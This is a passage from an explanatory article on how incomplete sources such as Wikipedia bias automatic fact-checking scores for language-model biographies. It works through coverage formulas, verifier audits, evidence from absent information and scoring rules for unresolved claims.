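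The original model's drop in precision from 35 to 14 percent comes from this comparison. The model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims each, of which the web supported 12.0 and Wikipedia 5.5. The two checks gave the same verdict on 72.9 percent of claims.

These figures are enough to calculate how many of the claims that Wikipedia did not support had support on the web. Let $w$ be the number of claims per biography with support only on the web, and $k$ the number with support only in Wikipedia. Then

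$$w-k=12.0-5.5=6.5$$

$$w+k=(1-0.729)\times 27.6\approx 7.5$$

This gives $w\approx 7.0$ and $k\approx 0.5$, and the other numbers follow by subtraction.

| Claims per biography | Wikipedia supports | Wikipedia does not support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web supports | 5.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Web does not support | 0.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Total | 5.5 | 22.1 | 27.6 |

The web therefore supports 7.0 of the 22.1 claims that Wikipedia does not, or about 32 percent. Amatya and colleagues do not report this share, which is calculated from rounded averages. It doesn't depend much on the agreement figure. Even if Wikipedia never supported a claim that the web did not, the share would be 6.5 out of 22.1, or 29 percent.

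The choice of source also changed the ranking of the training methods, even though the same verifier checked the same claims. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the original model when claims were checked against the web but above it when they were checked against Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

The 32 percent comes from one small model, and newer or larger models may make different kinds of claims. The automatic verdicts may also be wrong. The web check may accept a claim because of a page about someone else with the same name, and the Wikipedia check may reject one because the keyword search missed a passage or the verifier misread it. The figure therefore combines all three causes of wrong rejections and does not show how many claims were rejected because Wikipedia lacked the information.

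Another problem is generic filler. After failing to recognise the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of the trained models explained that garden designers consider the climate. The web supports that claim, but nobody would expect to find it in an article about Suarez. Such claims account for only part of the difference between the sources. When a language model filtered out irrelevant claims, the original model's average number of web-supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.6. If the removed claims all had support only on the web, excluding them would reduce the 32 percent to about 27 percent.

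Both figures are higher than the 10 percent from the 2023 audit, but the studies counted different things. The human fact-checkers in 2023 could use all of Wikipedia, so they might have accepted a claim like the one about Taylor Hackford before the web search began. Their audit also covered only rare people, and the web probably has less information about them.

### How often the verifier misreads the evidence

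Two of the paper's authors tested the automatic verdicts by independently labelling 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the verdicts. Of these claims, 200 came from biographies and 100 from answers to other factual prompts. Each annotator could read the claim, the surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results. For biographies, they could also read up to ten Wikipedia passages.

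The two annotators both labelled 261 claims against the web evidence. They agreed on 203 of them (78 percent) when "Cannot tell from evidence" was counted as "Not supported" to match VeriScore's labels. On those 203 claims, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections, and thought that the search results supported the other 35 percent of rejected claims. VeriScore's precision is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, as Amatya and colleagues conclude.

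The audit measures only whether VeriScore misread the search results. The annotators could not run their own searches or use their own knowledge. If the search results had contained nothing about Rosdal's teaching job, they would have chosen "Cannot tell from evidence", and the audit would have counted VeriScore's rejection as correct. The 65 percent can therefore include true claims that the source lacked or the search missed, so it is not the share of rejected claims that are false.

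The same audit found that the Wikipedia check also misread evidence. The two annotators confirmed 76 percent of its acceptances and 78 percent of its rejections. These figures, like those for the web, exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably harder to judge.

The 35 percent also cannot be used as an error rate for all rejected claims, because Amatya and colleagues balanced their sample. For each model and type of prompt, they chose similar numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and similar numbers of relevant and irrelevant ones. This gave the audit enough claims of each kind, but in different proportions from the models' actual answers.

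The mix of relevant and irrelevant claims in a sample can substantially change the error rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that misreading makes a verifier wrong in 10 percent of its rejections of relevant claims and 60 percent of its rejections of irrelevant ones. In a sample with equal numbers of each, 35 percent of the rejections would be wrong. If only a tenth of the rejected claims in real biographies were irrelevant, the rate would be 15 percent. To estimate the real rate, researchers would have to calculate the error rate for each group separately and weight it by that group's share of rejected claims in real biographies.

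## How far does the two-way score penalise people with few sources?

A biography of a sparsely documented person can score less than half as much as an equally truthful biography of a famous one. Suppose that a share $t$ of a biography's claims is true and that coverage is $k$, meaning that the fact-checker finds support for a share $k$ of those true claims. If it never accepts a false claim, the two-way score $s$ is

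$$s=t\times k$$

In the sentence about Rosdal, four of the six claims are true, so $t$ is 2/3. Her Wikipedia article supports three of those four, so $k$ is 3/4. The product $tk$ is 1/2, which matches the sentence's score of 50 percent.

The table applies the formula to two invented biographies, each 80 percent true.

| | Well-documented person | Sparsely documented person |
|---|---|---|
| True claims ($t$) | 80% | 80% |
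| Coverage ($k$) | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Two-way score | 76% | 32% |
| True claims rejected, as a share of all claims | 4% | 48% |
| Share of rejected claims that are true | 17% | 71% |

The whole 44-point gap comes from coverage. The last row also shows why no single estimate of how many rejected claims are true can apply to everyone.

The score falls by $t(1-k)$, so more truthful biographies lose more points at the same coverage. At a coverage of 0.40, a biography that is 95 percent true loses 57 points, while one that is 50 percent true loses 30.

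Real verifiers accept some share $a$ of false claims, which makes the score $tk+(1-t)a$. If $a$ is 5 percent, both scores in the table rise by one point and the gap stays the same. The gap would narrow if verifiers accepted more false claims about obscure people, for example by guessing a nationality from a name, but this would only offset the true claims they wrongly reject with false claims they wrongly accept.

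Coverage also depends on which details the biography includes. Wikipedia is more likely to give Rosdal's profession than her employer, so a detailed biography of her will usually have lower coverage than a short one. This could partly explain why Min and colleagues found, in the 2023 data, that claims near the end of a biography scored lower than claims near the beginning. They suggested that models have seen the later details less often in training and that early mistakes lead to further ones. Wikipedia may also be less likely to contain those details.

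### Two explanations for a falling score

In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent to 16 percent as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. The score of PerplexityAI, which could search the web, fell by half. The scores could have fallen because the sources contained less about obscure people, but also because the models had learned less about them and produced more fabricated claims.

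The score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it depends on two unknowns, the share of claims that are true and the coverage. A score of 16 percent could mean that 80 percent of the claims are true and coverage is 0.20, that 40 percent are true and coverage is 0.40, or that 17 percent are true and coverage is 0.95.

Min and colleagues measured rarity using Wikipedia page views and mentions as a guide to how often a person appears in a model's training data. People whom Wikipedia rarely mentions probably also have short articles, so truthfulness and coverage are both likely to fall as people become rarer, which makes the two even harder to separate.

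PerplexityAI's decline fits the coverage explanation, but search errors could also have contributed to it. A system that can search has less need to rely on memory, and earlier studies had found that search kept the accuracy of short answers fairly steady for rare subjects. However, searches for obscure people can return the wrong person. In one example from the 2023 data, a request for a biography of John Estes produced one of the actor William Estes. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained sentences that had nothing to do with the subject, which also lower the score.

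Min and colleagues' web audit, which confirmed 10 percent of the rejected claims about rare people, allows a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributes. If that rate also holds for the people on whom ChatGPT scored 16 percent, then the share of true claims was about

$$16\%+0.10\times 84\%\approx 24\%$$

On this estimate, poor source coverage reduced the score by a third, from 24 to 16 percent, but most of the fall from 80 percent came from false claims. Even if about 26 percent of the rejected claims were true, the top of the audit's confidence interval, the share of true claims would rise only to 38 percent. For 80 percent of ChatGPT's claims about these people to be true, 76 percent of the rejected claims would have to be true, and most of those would have to be facts that were not found online during the audit. That seems unlikely, although the audit doesn't rule it out.

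Newer models also score lower on rare subjects. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (*The Chronicles of RiDiC*, 2026) tested three language models on 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, using a checker adapted from FActScore. They grouped the subjects by the page views of their Wikipedia articles. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 74 percent on the most popular rivers to 50 percent on the least popular, and that of the much smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 58 to 25 percent.

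Braslavski and colleagues then gave the checker more evidence, which should raise coverage without changing what the models had written. They added the top ten results of a Wikipedia search and, for the least popular subjects, the pages that link to the subject's own article. Some rejected claims then passed. One was GPT-5's claim that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength, which the checker accepted only when it could read the linking pages.

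The overall effect was small. For the least popular rivers, the search results raised Llama's score from 25 to 29 percent and GPT-5's from 50 to 53 percent, while GPT-5's scores for the least popular disasters and cars fell slightly. Extra pages also lowered the scores for the most popular subjects, possibly because irrelevant passages misled the verifier. GPT-5's score for the most popular rivers, for example, fell from 74 to 66 percent. The experiment therefore probably understates the benefit of better coverage. It also cannot measure the effect of facts that are missing from Wikipedia altogether.

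A separate test of river lengths gives clearer evidence that models know less about rare subjects. Braslavski and colleagues took the length from each answer that gave one and compared it with the figure in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Every river compared had a reference figure, so missing evidence could not worsen the results. Llama's typical error (root mean square) was 84 km for the most popular rivers and 223 km for the least popular, even though popular rivers are generally longer. GPT-5's rose from 51 to 99 km. Wikidata has occasional errors, such as a length of 1.6 miles for the Chicago River, where Wikipedia gave 156, but these are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

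### Checking the same biographies against shorter articles

Researchers can isolate the effect of coverage by checking the same biographies against different sources. The share of true claims stays the same, so any change in the score must come from the evidence or from how the checker handles it. *Multi-FAct* did this in 2024 with biographies of 157 people from the 2023 FActScore data, which human fact-checkers had already labelled.

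The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers took each person's Wikipedia article in German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Swahili, Chinese, Korean or Bengali, where one existed, and had GPT-3.5 translate it into English.
2. They gave the translation to an automated checker in place of the English article.
3. They compared the resulting score with the one based on the human labels.

The error was close to zero with the original English articles, fairly low with the French, Spanish and German ones, and higher with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. It shrank roughly linearly as the articles grew longer.

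The formula predicts this. If coverage is $k_E$ with the English article and $k_L$ with the replacement, the score should fall by $t(k_E-k_L)$. The fall is linear in article length only if coverage rises at a constant rate with length. Coverage cannot do so indefinitely, because it cannot exceed 1 and a very long article will eventually add details that no biography mentions.

Another test makes it less likely that translation errors explain the result. The researchers translated the labelled biographies into each of the eight languages with GPT-4, translated them back with GPT-3.5, and scored them against the English articles. The average error stayed within four points for every language. The test covered the translation of biographies rather than Wikipedia articles, though the two kinds of text are similar.

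The researchers also repeated the comparison with unusually long articles. For each language, they drew 10,000 people at random from its Wikipedia and, among those who also had an English article, kept the 100 with the longest articles in that language. They generated new English biographies of these people and checked them against both articles. The relationship with length held. Even these long Korean articles averaged 1,521 words after translation, compared with 5,144 for the English articles on the same people. The Swahili articles averaged 866 words, compared with 5,003.

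Pooling articles across languages reduced the error. It was close to zero when the checker could use the articles from all the European languages except English, or from all eight languages. With the Asian-language articles combined, it was 0.2, or 20 points on a 100-point scale, still smaller than with any one of those languages alone. The average human score for a sample of ChatGPT's biographies in the same study was about 63 percent. A 20-point error in the direction the formula predicts would reduce that to about 43 percent.

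*Multi-FAct* acknowledges that pooling doesn't help people who have only one short article across all languages. It also does not deal with cases where articles contradict each other.

The main limitation is that the human labels record support in English Wikipedia, not truth. The experiment therefore measures the points a biography loses when a thinner article replaces the English one, but not the points it had already lost because the English article was incomplete. The experiment is strong evidence that coverage affects the score, but it cannot show how much of ChatGPT's fall from 80 to 16 percent was due to coverage.

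Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) report a similar effect in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, which covers 19 languages and six openly available models. They asked the models for biographies in each language and checked each biography twice, against the Wikipedia summary in that language and, after translation, against the English summary. They grouped the languages by how much web text is available in each.

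| Language of the biography | Score against English Wikipedia | Score against Wikipedia in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource, such as French and Chinese | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource, such as Hindi and Turkish | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource, such as Bengali and Swahili | 47.6% | 44.4% |

Scores were 11 to 14 points lower against the same-language summary for the high- and medium-resource languages. The three-point gap for low-resource languages may mean little, because the two English scores differ by 1.5 points even though both checks use English Wikipedia. The columns also differ in more than coverage, since the verifier had to work in other languages for the same-language check and is probably worse at this.

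When Chataigner and colleagues scored English Wikipedia summaries against themselves, coverage was still below 100 percent, though usually above 90. Some of the penalty therefore comes from checker errors and affects famous people too.

### Who has few sources?

About four in five biographies on English Wikipedia are of men. WikiProject Women in Red, whose volunteers write articles about women, counted 430,722 biographies of women among 2,119,863 in March 2026, or 20.3 percent. *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (Koren, 2025) notes that the other language editions seem to be at least as lopsided.

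These figures show who has an article, but coverage also depends on how much information Wikipedia has about each person. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*, women have less comprehensive infoboxes (the summary tables at the top of many articles) and appear less often in articles other than their own. A checker that searches all of Wikipedia would therefore find less additional evidence about them.

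The pattern does not hold in every profession. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study in which female biology professors are now more likely than male ones to have a Wikipedia biography, after the earlier trend reversed in 2022. *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have* (Women in Academia Report, 2026) reports that 19.4 percent of female full professors and 12.7 percent of male ones have a biography. More than 80 percent of full professors of each sex therefore have none, as do about 97 percent of female associate professors and 99 percent of male ones.

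English Wikipedia can also be a poor source on someone who does have an article there. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared articles on 300 women from non-English-speaking countries. The English articles contained 30.9 claims on average, and the French, Chinese or Azerbaijani articles on the same women contained 89.3. If a model accurately repeated everything in the longer articles, the English ones could support at most about a third of its claims, even if every English claim also appeared in the longer articles. The researchers deliberately chose women whose non-English articles were richer, so this gap isn't typical, but it shows that a coverage of 0.40 is realistic for some people.

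The size of a Wikipedia edition has little to do with the number of people who speak the language. In figures Chataigner and colleagues collected in 2024, French Wikipedia had 2.6 million articles for 310 million speakers and Hindi Wikipedia had 162,000 for 610 million, so French had about 32 times as many articles per speaker. Bengali had 154,000 articles for 273 million speakers, and Swahili had 80,000 for 72 million. These counts include every kind of article, so they are only a rough guide to the number of biographies.

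Coverage is also uneven by region. Braslavski and colleagues' data include 3,706 natural disasters with an English Wikipedia article. Wikidata lists only 88 of these in Africa, though it gives no location for 39 percent of the full set. The data cover events rather than people, but biographies often depend on the same kinds of local sources.

The benchmarks leave out the people with the least documentation. Even the "very rare" people in the 2023 study all had Wikipedia pages, which most professors do not. Chataigner and colleagues required a page in all 19 languages, which left them with 485 well-known figures, a large share of them American. Braslavski and colleagues removed very short articles because they would have had nothing to check the answers against. That is sensible, but it means the published scores probably understate the penalty. A checker that reads only the subject's own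 page has zero coverage of someone without one, so it would give their biography a zero however accurate it was.

Searching the web helps some of these people but not all. In *LLMpedia*, 28.2 percent of the subjects without a Wikipedia article had no usable evidence on the web either.

### Which comparisons can the score support?

Comparisons between people are unreliable unless their coverage is similar. If a president's biography scores 76 percent and a botanist's scores 32 percent, the model was not necessarily more truthful about the president. The score ranks two biographies correctly by truthfulness only if the difference in truthfulness outweighs any difference in coverage.

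The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Suppose a model is 80 percent truthful about both men and women, but coverage is 0.75 for the men in the sample and 0.60 for the women. The scores would be 60 and 48 percent, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model invents more about women. Equal scores can also mislead, because higher coverage of one group can hide more false claims about it.

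Choosing well-documented people reduces this problem but limits how far the results generalise. *Multi-FAct* scored GPT-4's English biographies of people who were heads of state or government in 2015. Average scores ranged only from 61 percent for Africa and Europe to 63 percent for the Americas. National leaders have substantial articles wherever they are from, so these scores are weak evidence of how the model would do on a local politician in Kenya or Peru.

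Scores can't be compared reliably across languages if each language is checked against its own Wikipedia, so *Multi-FAct* translated all the biographies into English and checked them against the same English articles. Those articles still cover some people better than others, and models may write different details in different languages.

Comparisons between two models are safer if both write about the same people and the checker uses the same source. If coverage is the same for both, it doesn't affect their ranking, but it can shrink the gap between their scores. At a coverage of 0.40, models that are 80 and 70 percent truthful score 32 and 28 percent, a difference of four points instead of ten. If the scores still vary as much from one biography to the next, detecting the smaller difference with the same confidence would take about six times as many biographies.

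Coverage may still differ between the models, because their biographies can include different facts about the same person. Suppose model A writes mostly about careers and awards, and is 80 percent truthful with a coverage of 0.40. Model B adds details about childhood and family, and is 85 percent truthful with a coverage of 0.35. Model A scores 32 percent and model B just under 30 percent, although B is more truthful. Comparing biographies of similar length and detail reduces this risk.

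Averaging over many people can also reverse a ranking, even if coverage of each person is the same for both models. In this invented example, the benchmark has one famous and one obscure person:

| | Famous person ($k=0.95$) | Obscure person ($k=0.40$) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, true claims | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Model B, true claims | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Model A, score | 85.5% | 20% | 52.8% |
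| Model B, score | 76% | 28% | 52% |

Model B is more truthful on average, but model A has the higher score. A ten-point gain in truthfulness adds 9.5 points to the score for the famous person but only four for the obscure one, so doing well on obscure people counts for less in the benchmark. Reporting the scores separately for each level of documentation would show that model B clearly leads on the obscure person.

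Refusals can cause a similar problem. FActScore leaves them out of the average, so a model that declines to write about obscure people is scored on a group with better average coverage than one that attempts everybody. Researchers can avoid this by comparing models only on the people both wrote about, and reporting refusals separately.

Differences of about one point between models may not hold when the source changes. When Amatya and colleagues used web search, FLAME and FactGRPO scored about one point below the original model, but both overtook it when the check switched to Wikipedia. KnowRL, another trained model, was seven points behind on the web check and remained significantly behind on the Wikipedia check.

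## When does silence in the sources show that a claim is false?

Silence in a source counts against a claim only to the extent that the source would be likely to mention the claim if it were true. A film star whose long Wikipedia article doesn't mention an Academy Award probably never won one, but may well have donated to charity even if the article doesn't mention that either. Most fact-checking rules don't account for this difference, and either never treat silence as evidence of falsehood or count as false every claim the source doesn't mention.

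### Two rules for missing evidence

The first rule in the *LLMpedia* prompt is "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gave similar instructions to people checking claims against sets of news articles. If the articles didn't mention something, the checkers had to choose "insufficient evidence", even for a fact they knew, such as the capital of the United States. They could choose "refuted" only if the articles contradicted the claim or strongly implied that it was false.

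Many professional fact-checking organisations mark a claim as refuted when no supporting evidence exists, even if they have found nothing against it, according to the annotation guidelines for *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023). *AVERITEC* contains 4,568 claims that 50 such organisations had investigated. Its annotators had to label claims with no evidence either way "not enough evidence", whatever the organisation's verdict.

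The organisations' practice is easier to defend for rumours than for biographies, because journalists tend to investigate claims that already look doubtful. In each part of the dataset, 57 to 62 percent of the claims are labelled "refuted". The sentence about Rosdal's teaching job, by contrast, was not selected for looking doubtful.

The guidelines also allow an exception. Annotators could choose "refuted" without contradicting evidence if the claim was extremely unlikely, but not if they still felt doubt. Three examples show how this works:

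| Claim | What the annotator finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Shakira is Canadian | A wealth of information about her, none of it linking her to Canada | Refuted |
| India's government has announced an internet shutdown | No announcement, but the official channels don't publish in English | Not enough evidence |
| Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide one since independence | No earlier curfew, but records of one might not be online | Not enough evidence |

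The second claim would have counted as refuted if annotators had been able to find the Indian government's regular announcements. In the Kenyan case, silence about an earlier curfew would support the claim, but the guidelines don't let annotators rely on silence there either.

An annotator checking another claim, that India's central bank had banned 2,000-rupee notes, first established that the bank posts all its official communications on its website, then looked there for the announcement. The guidelines recommend a similar check for quotations. Before rejecting a quotation they can't find, annotators should show that other quotations from the same person are available, if possible on the same topic. If they find no other quotations from that person, they should choose "not enough evidence".

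### Closed and open worlds

In database theory, anything that a database neither contains nor implies is false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates the closed-world assumption with an airline's database. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a user can conclude that the flight doesn't go there. The assumption is reasonable here because an airline knows all its own flights, and practical because the airline could never list every connection it doesn't offer.

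Reiter warned that the closed-world assumption, which treats a claim as false when a database doesn't support it, presumes total knowledge of the subject. Four lines of Wikipedia fall far short of that for Rosdal's life. Anyone who reads the label "not supported" as "false" is making this assumption, although the label itself doesn't require it.

The closed-world assumption can lead to contradictions. Suppose Rosdal's article said she was born in either Odense or Aarhus. It would establish neither birthplace, so a closed-world reader would reject both, although one of them must be right. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a large class of databases that exclude such statements, but biographies often contain them.

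A closed-world assumption makes more sense when the task is to stay within a given text. Metropolitansky and Larson's program checks AI-written summaries and answers against their source documents. If it finds no relevant sentence, it labels the claim "Not Fully Supported". Silence here shows that the AI added material, which is the fault the program is meant to detect, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

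The open-world assumption has the opposite weakness, because under it a database of purely positive facts can never answer "no" (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023, *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*). A verifier reading ordinary text can still reject a birth year if the text gives a different one. But it could not use Shakira's birth in Colombia to reject the claim that she is Canadian, because someone born there can also hold Canadian citizenship.

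Database researchers have therefore developed compromises that treat some parts of a database as complete and others as possibly incomplete. One of these, the partial completeness assumption, is that if a database lists at least one value for a property of a subject, it lists all of them. Under this assumption, if the database lists only one award for Marie Curie, she won no others, but if it lists no pets, she may or may not have had some. The same rule would make the claim of a second moss catalogue false, because Rosdal's article lists only one, and leave the claim about the teaching job unresolved, because the article lists no employer.

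Razniewski and colleagues report that the assumption often holds, but their sample entry on Curie shows how it can fail. It lists two of an assumed 37 awards and omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### Bayes' rule for silence

A compromise of this kind still sorts claims into two groups, those on which silence counts and those on which it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, allows for degrees. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true before anyone checks it, and let $k$ be the coverage for that kind of claim about that person. If sources never state or contradict a false claim, then

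$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p(1-k)}{p(1-k)+(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the claim is true and the source is silent. The denominator adds the probability that the claim is false, in which case the source is always silent.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 claims that people won a major film award are true, a prior of 70 percent. If coverage is 95 percent, the fact-checker finds support for 665 of the true claims and nothing on the other 35 or the 300 false ones. Of the 335 claims without evidence, 35, or about 10 percent, are true.

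With 1,000 claims about donations to charity, the same prior, but a coverage of only 30 percent, the fact-checker finds support for 210 of the 700 true claims and nothing on the other 490. Of the 790 claims without evidence, 490 are true, or about 62 percent. Silence lowers the probability that a claim is true by only eight points, so each of these claims is still more likely to be true than false.

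The table gives the probability that a claim is true after the fact-checker finds nothing, for other values of the prior and coverage.

| Coverage | Prior 50% | Prior 70% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 31% |
| 80% | 17% | 32% | 64% |
| 60% | 29% | 48% | 78% |
| 30% | 41% | 62% | 86% |
| 10% | 47% | 68% | 89% |

Under these assumptions, silence always lowers the probability that a claim is true, at least a little, so LLMpedia's rule is wrong as a general statement about evidence. It can still be a good rule for assigning labels, because silence does not contradict the claim.

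The formula assumes that no source ever states a false claim, which is unrealistic, but small departures from this assumption change the results little. If sources stated 5 percent of false claims, the probabilities after silence would be 11 percent for the award and 63 percent for the donation. Silence would stop being evidence against a claim only if sources stated false claims at the same rate as true ones.

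The assumption that sources never contradict a false claim matters more. Suppose Wikipedia gives the birthplace of 60 percent of people like Rosdal, and the claim is that she was born in Odense. If the claim is true, there is a 40 percent chance that her article doesn't give her birthplace. The chance is the same if the claim is false, because an article that gave her birthplace would contradict the claim. Silence therefore leaves the prior unchanged, and LLMpedia's rule is exactly right in this case. Silence is the strongest evidence against claims about things that a source would record if they happened but would not deny if they didn't, such as awards, convictions and film roles.

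Coverage also depends on the search, so a program's failure to find an award is much weaker evidence than a careful reader's. A person who reads the whole article may have 95 percent coverage of major awards. In Walden and colleagues' tests, the best search method for introductions found only 68 percent of the relevant sentences. At that rate, a program's coverage would fall to about 65 percent, and a claim on which it found nothing would still have a 45 percent chance of being true.

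### Julia Faye and Kang Ji-hwan

Both kinds of silence appear among the claims that Min and colleagues classified as "page-level contradiction". One was that Julia Faye had a role in *Cleopatra*, which PerplexityAI had listed among her notable films. Another was that Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity.

Faye's own article and the film's could both have mentioned her role. Suppose her article would list a true role 70 percent of the time and the film's article 60 percent of the time. If the two were independent, both would omit a true role 12 percent of the time. Given a 70 percent prior, the probability that she appeared in the film would fall to 22 percent if neither article mentioned the role.

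But the two articles' omissions are probably not independent, because a small or uncredited part is likely to be missing from both. If such a part had a 30 percent chance of being mentioned in one article and a 10 percent chance in the other, both would omit it 63 percent of the time, and the probability that Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* would fall only to 60 percent. The silence is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that *Cleopatra* was one of her notable films than against the claim that she appeared in it at all.

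The prior is also hard to set. Faye appeared in more than 30 films by Cecil B. DeMille, who directed *Cleopatra*, so the role is more plausible for her than for most actresses of the time. But the same connection would make it easy for a language model to give her the role by mistake.

Kang's own article was the only obvious place for his donations to appear, and Wikipedia often omits such details. The claim is also hard to rule out because any two gifts to different charities might make it true. If coverage of donations is about 30 percent and the prior probability that the claim is true is 70 percent, then a claim that Min and colleagues classified as a "contradiction" was probably true. That prior is close to PerplexityAI's overall score of 71.5 percent, though claims this vague may be true more often.

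One category thus includes both claims that we have fairly good reason to doubt and claims that we have only very weak reason to doubt. Min and colleagues reason that Wikipedia should have mentioned such facts, which is reasonably plausible for a notable film role but doubtful for charity donations.

### Silence about people with few sources

Silence is usually the weakest evidence against claims about sparsely documented people, because their coverage is low. Suppose a model writes that a famous chemist once taught at a girls' school, and we initially think the claim is 70 percent likely to be true. If Wikipedia would mention such a job 80 percent of the time, its absence from the article lowers that probability to 32 percent. For Rosdal, whose article has four lines, coverage of such a job might be 10 percent, and its absence would lower the probability only from 70 to 68 percent.

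Models know less about obscure people, so the prior probability that a claim about them is true may be much lower. The 2023 web audit implied that about 24 percent of ChatGPT's claims about the rarest people were true. With that prior and 10 percent coverage, Wikipedia's silence lowers the probability only to 22 percent. A reader would be right to distrust the claim, but almost entirely because the model is unreliable on such people.

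Some claims about obscure people, if true, would appear in public records even if little else had been written about those people. For example, ChatGPT falsely attributed murders to Arve Hjalmar Holmen. If the Norwegian press covered 99 percent of such murders and the claim had a 70 percent prior probability, finding no report would lower that probability to 2 percent. The search would need to include Norwegian news, because the absence of an English Wikipedia article about him would be almost no evidence against the claim.

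### Can anyone estimate the coverage?

The figures of 95 percent coverage for film awards and 30 percent for charity donations are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values. But rough guesses are often enough to tell whether silence is strong or weak evidence that a claim is false. If the coverage of awards is anywhere from 90 to 99 percent, the probability that an award missing from the sources is real is between 2 and 19 percent. If the coverage of donations is between 20 and 40 percent, the probability for a missing donation is between 58 and 65 percent.

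Rejecting every undocumented claim as false also means guessing about coverage, because it assumes that coverage is nearly complete. If a claim has a 70 percent prior probability of being true, silence makes it more likely false than true only if coverage is above 57 percent. Coverage must be about 98 percent for silence to reduce the probability that the claim is true to below 5 percent. A fact-checker with no reason to believe that coverage is that high has no basis for calling the claim false.

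Coverage can also be measured, at least for some kinds of claim. For a major award, a researcher could take the official list of winners and count how many of their articles mention the award. There is no such list for donations. Razniewski and colleagues point out a related problem with hobbies, which also applies to Rosdal's cello: it's unclear what a complete list would contain. Albert Einstein played the violin, but he may also have liked walking or eating chocolate.

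Their survey covers several methods for predicting whether a database has all the values of a given property for a given person. One method combines clues such as these:

- The person's Wikipedia article is longer than some threshold.
- The database already has at least one value for the property.
- The number of values has not changed in recent editions.

Crowd workers label examples, and a program learns from them which combinations of clues indicate completeness. In tests on two large databases, Wikidata and YAGO, the program scored between 90 and 100 percent for nine of ten properties on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Birthplace, nationality and gender were easy, but it scored lower on spouses because it was hard to predict whether someone had married more people than the database listed.

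When a person's article was long, the database was usually complete for the properties tested, but it was also complete for many people with shorter articles. A short article is therefore weak evidence that a particular fact is missing. *Multi-FAct* also suggests that length helps in estimating coverage, since the error in its scores shrank as articles grew longer, but its results don't show which kinds of fact a short article omits.

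The wording of a source can also suggest that a claim is false. If an article mentions "her daughters Irène and Eve", most readers would infer that Marie Curie had no other children, because a writer would normally have mentioned any others. Programs trained to recognise such complete lists had F1 scores between 45 and 75 percent, so a verifier couldn't yet rely on them alone.

Biologists can estimate the size of a population without counting every animal. In Razniewski and colleagues' example, a biologist marks seven fish in a pond and releases them. The next day, 40 percent of the fish caught are marked, so the seven were probably about 40 percent of the total, and the pond holds roughly 17 fish. Comparing two sources in a similar way can give a rough estimate of coverage. In Amatya and colleagues' data, the web supported 12.0 claims per biography, and Wikipedia also supported 5.0 of those,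 so Wikipedia covered about 42 percent of the claims known from the web. Repeating this separately for awards, jobs and donations would give the figures needed for Bayes' rule.

The method assumes that the two samples are independent, but websites often copy Wikipedia or record the same prominent facts, which makes coverage look higher than it is. Generic claims that have support on the web but don't belong in a biography make it look lower. The comparison also leaves out facts that neither source contains. If the only record of Rosdal's teaching job is a staff register in Odense, the job doesn't count among the claims that Wikipedia missed, so the estimate is likely to be most inflated for people like her.

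## What do three-way labels change?

A third label separates claims the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't address, but researchers still have to decide how to score the unresolved ones. The sentence about Rosdal has three supported claims, one contradicted claim (the 1938 date) and two unresolved claims (the school and the cello). It scores 50 percent if unresolved claims count as errors, 67 percent if they get half credit, and 75 percent if they are left out.

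### Four ways to score an unresolved claim

| Treatment of unresolved claims | Calculation for Rosdal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 3 / 6 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 3 / (3 + 1) | 75% |
| Give them half credit | (3 + 1) / 6 | 67% |
| Report them separately | 3, 1 and 2 out of 6 | 50% supported, 17% contradicted, 33% unresolved |

Counting unresolved claims as errors brings back the two-way score. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *VERIFACT* when checking long answers to questions from chatbot users and Reddit. Their program, VeriFact, labels each fact supported, contradicted or undecided, but their "precision" is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts. *ElementCheck* also assigns three labels, then merges contradicted and undecided in its main results.

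Leaving out unresolved claims means precision is calculated only over resolved claims. *LLMpedia* and *It's All Training* both publish this figure and the rate for each label, so readers can count unresolved claims differently.

None of these four papers gives part credit, but the idea helps to explain the other rules. Let $S$, $C$ and $U$ be the supported, contradicted and unresolved shares of all claims, and let $w$ be the credit for an unresolved claim. The score is then

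$$S+wU$$

Counting unresolved claims as errors means setting $w$ to 0. Leaving them out has the same effect as setting $w$ to $S/(S+C)$, because

$$S+\frac{S}{S+C}\,U=\frac{S\,(S+C+U)}{S+C}=\frac{S}{S+C}$$

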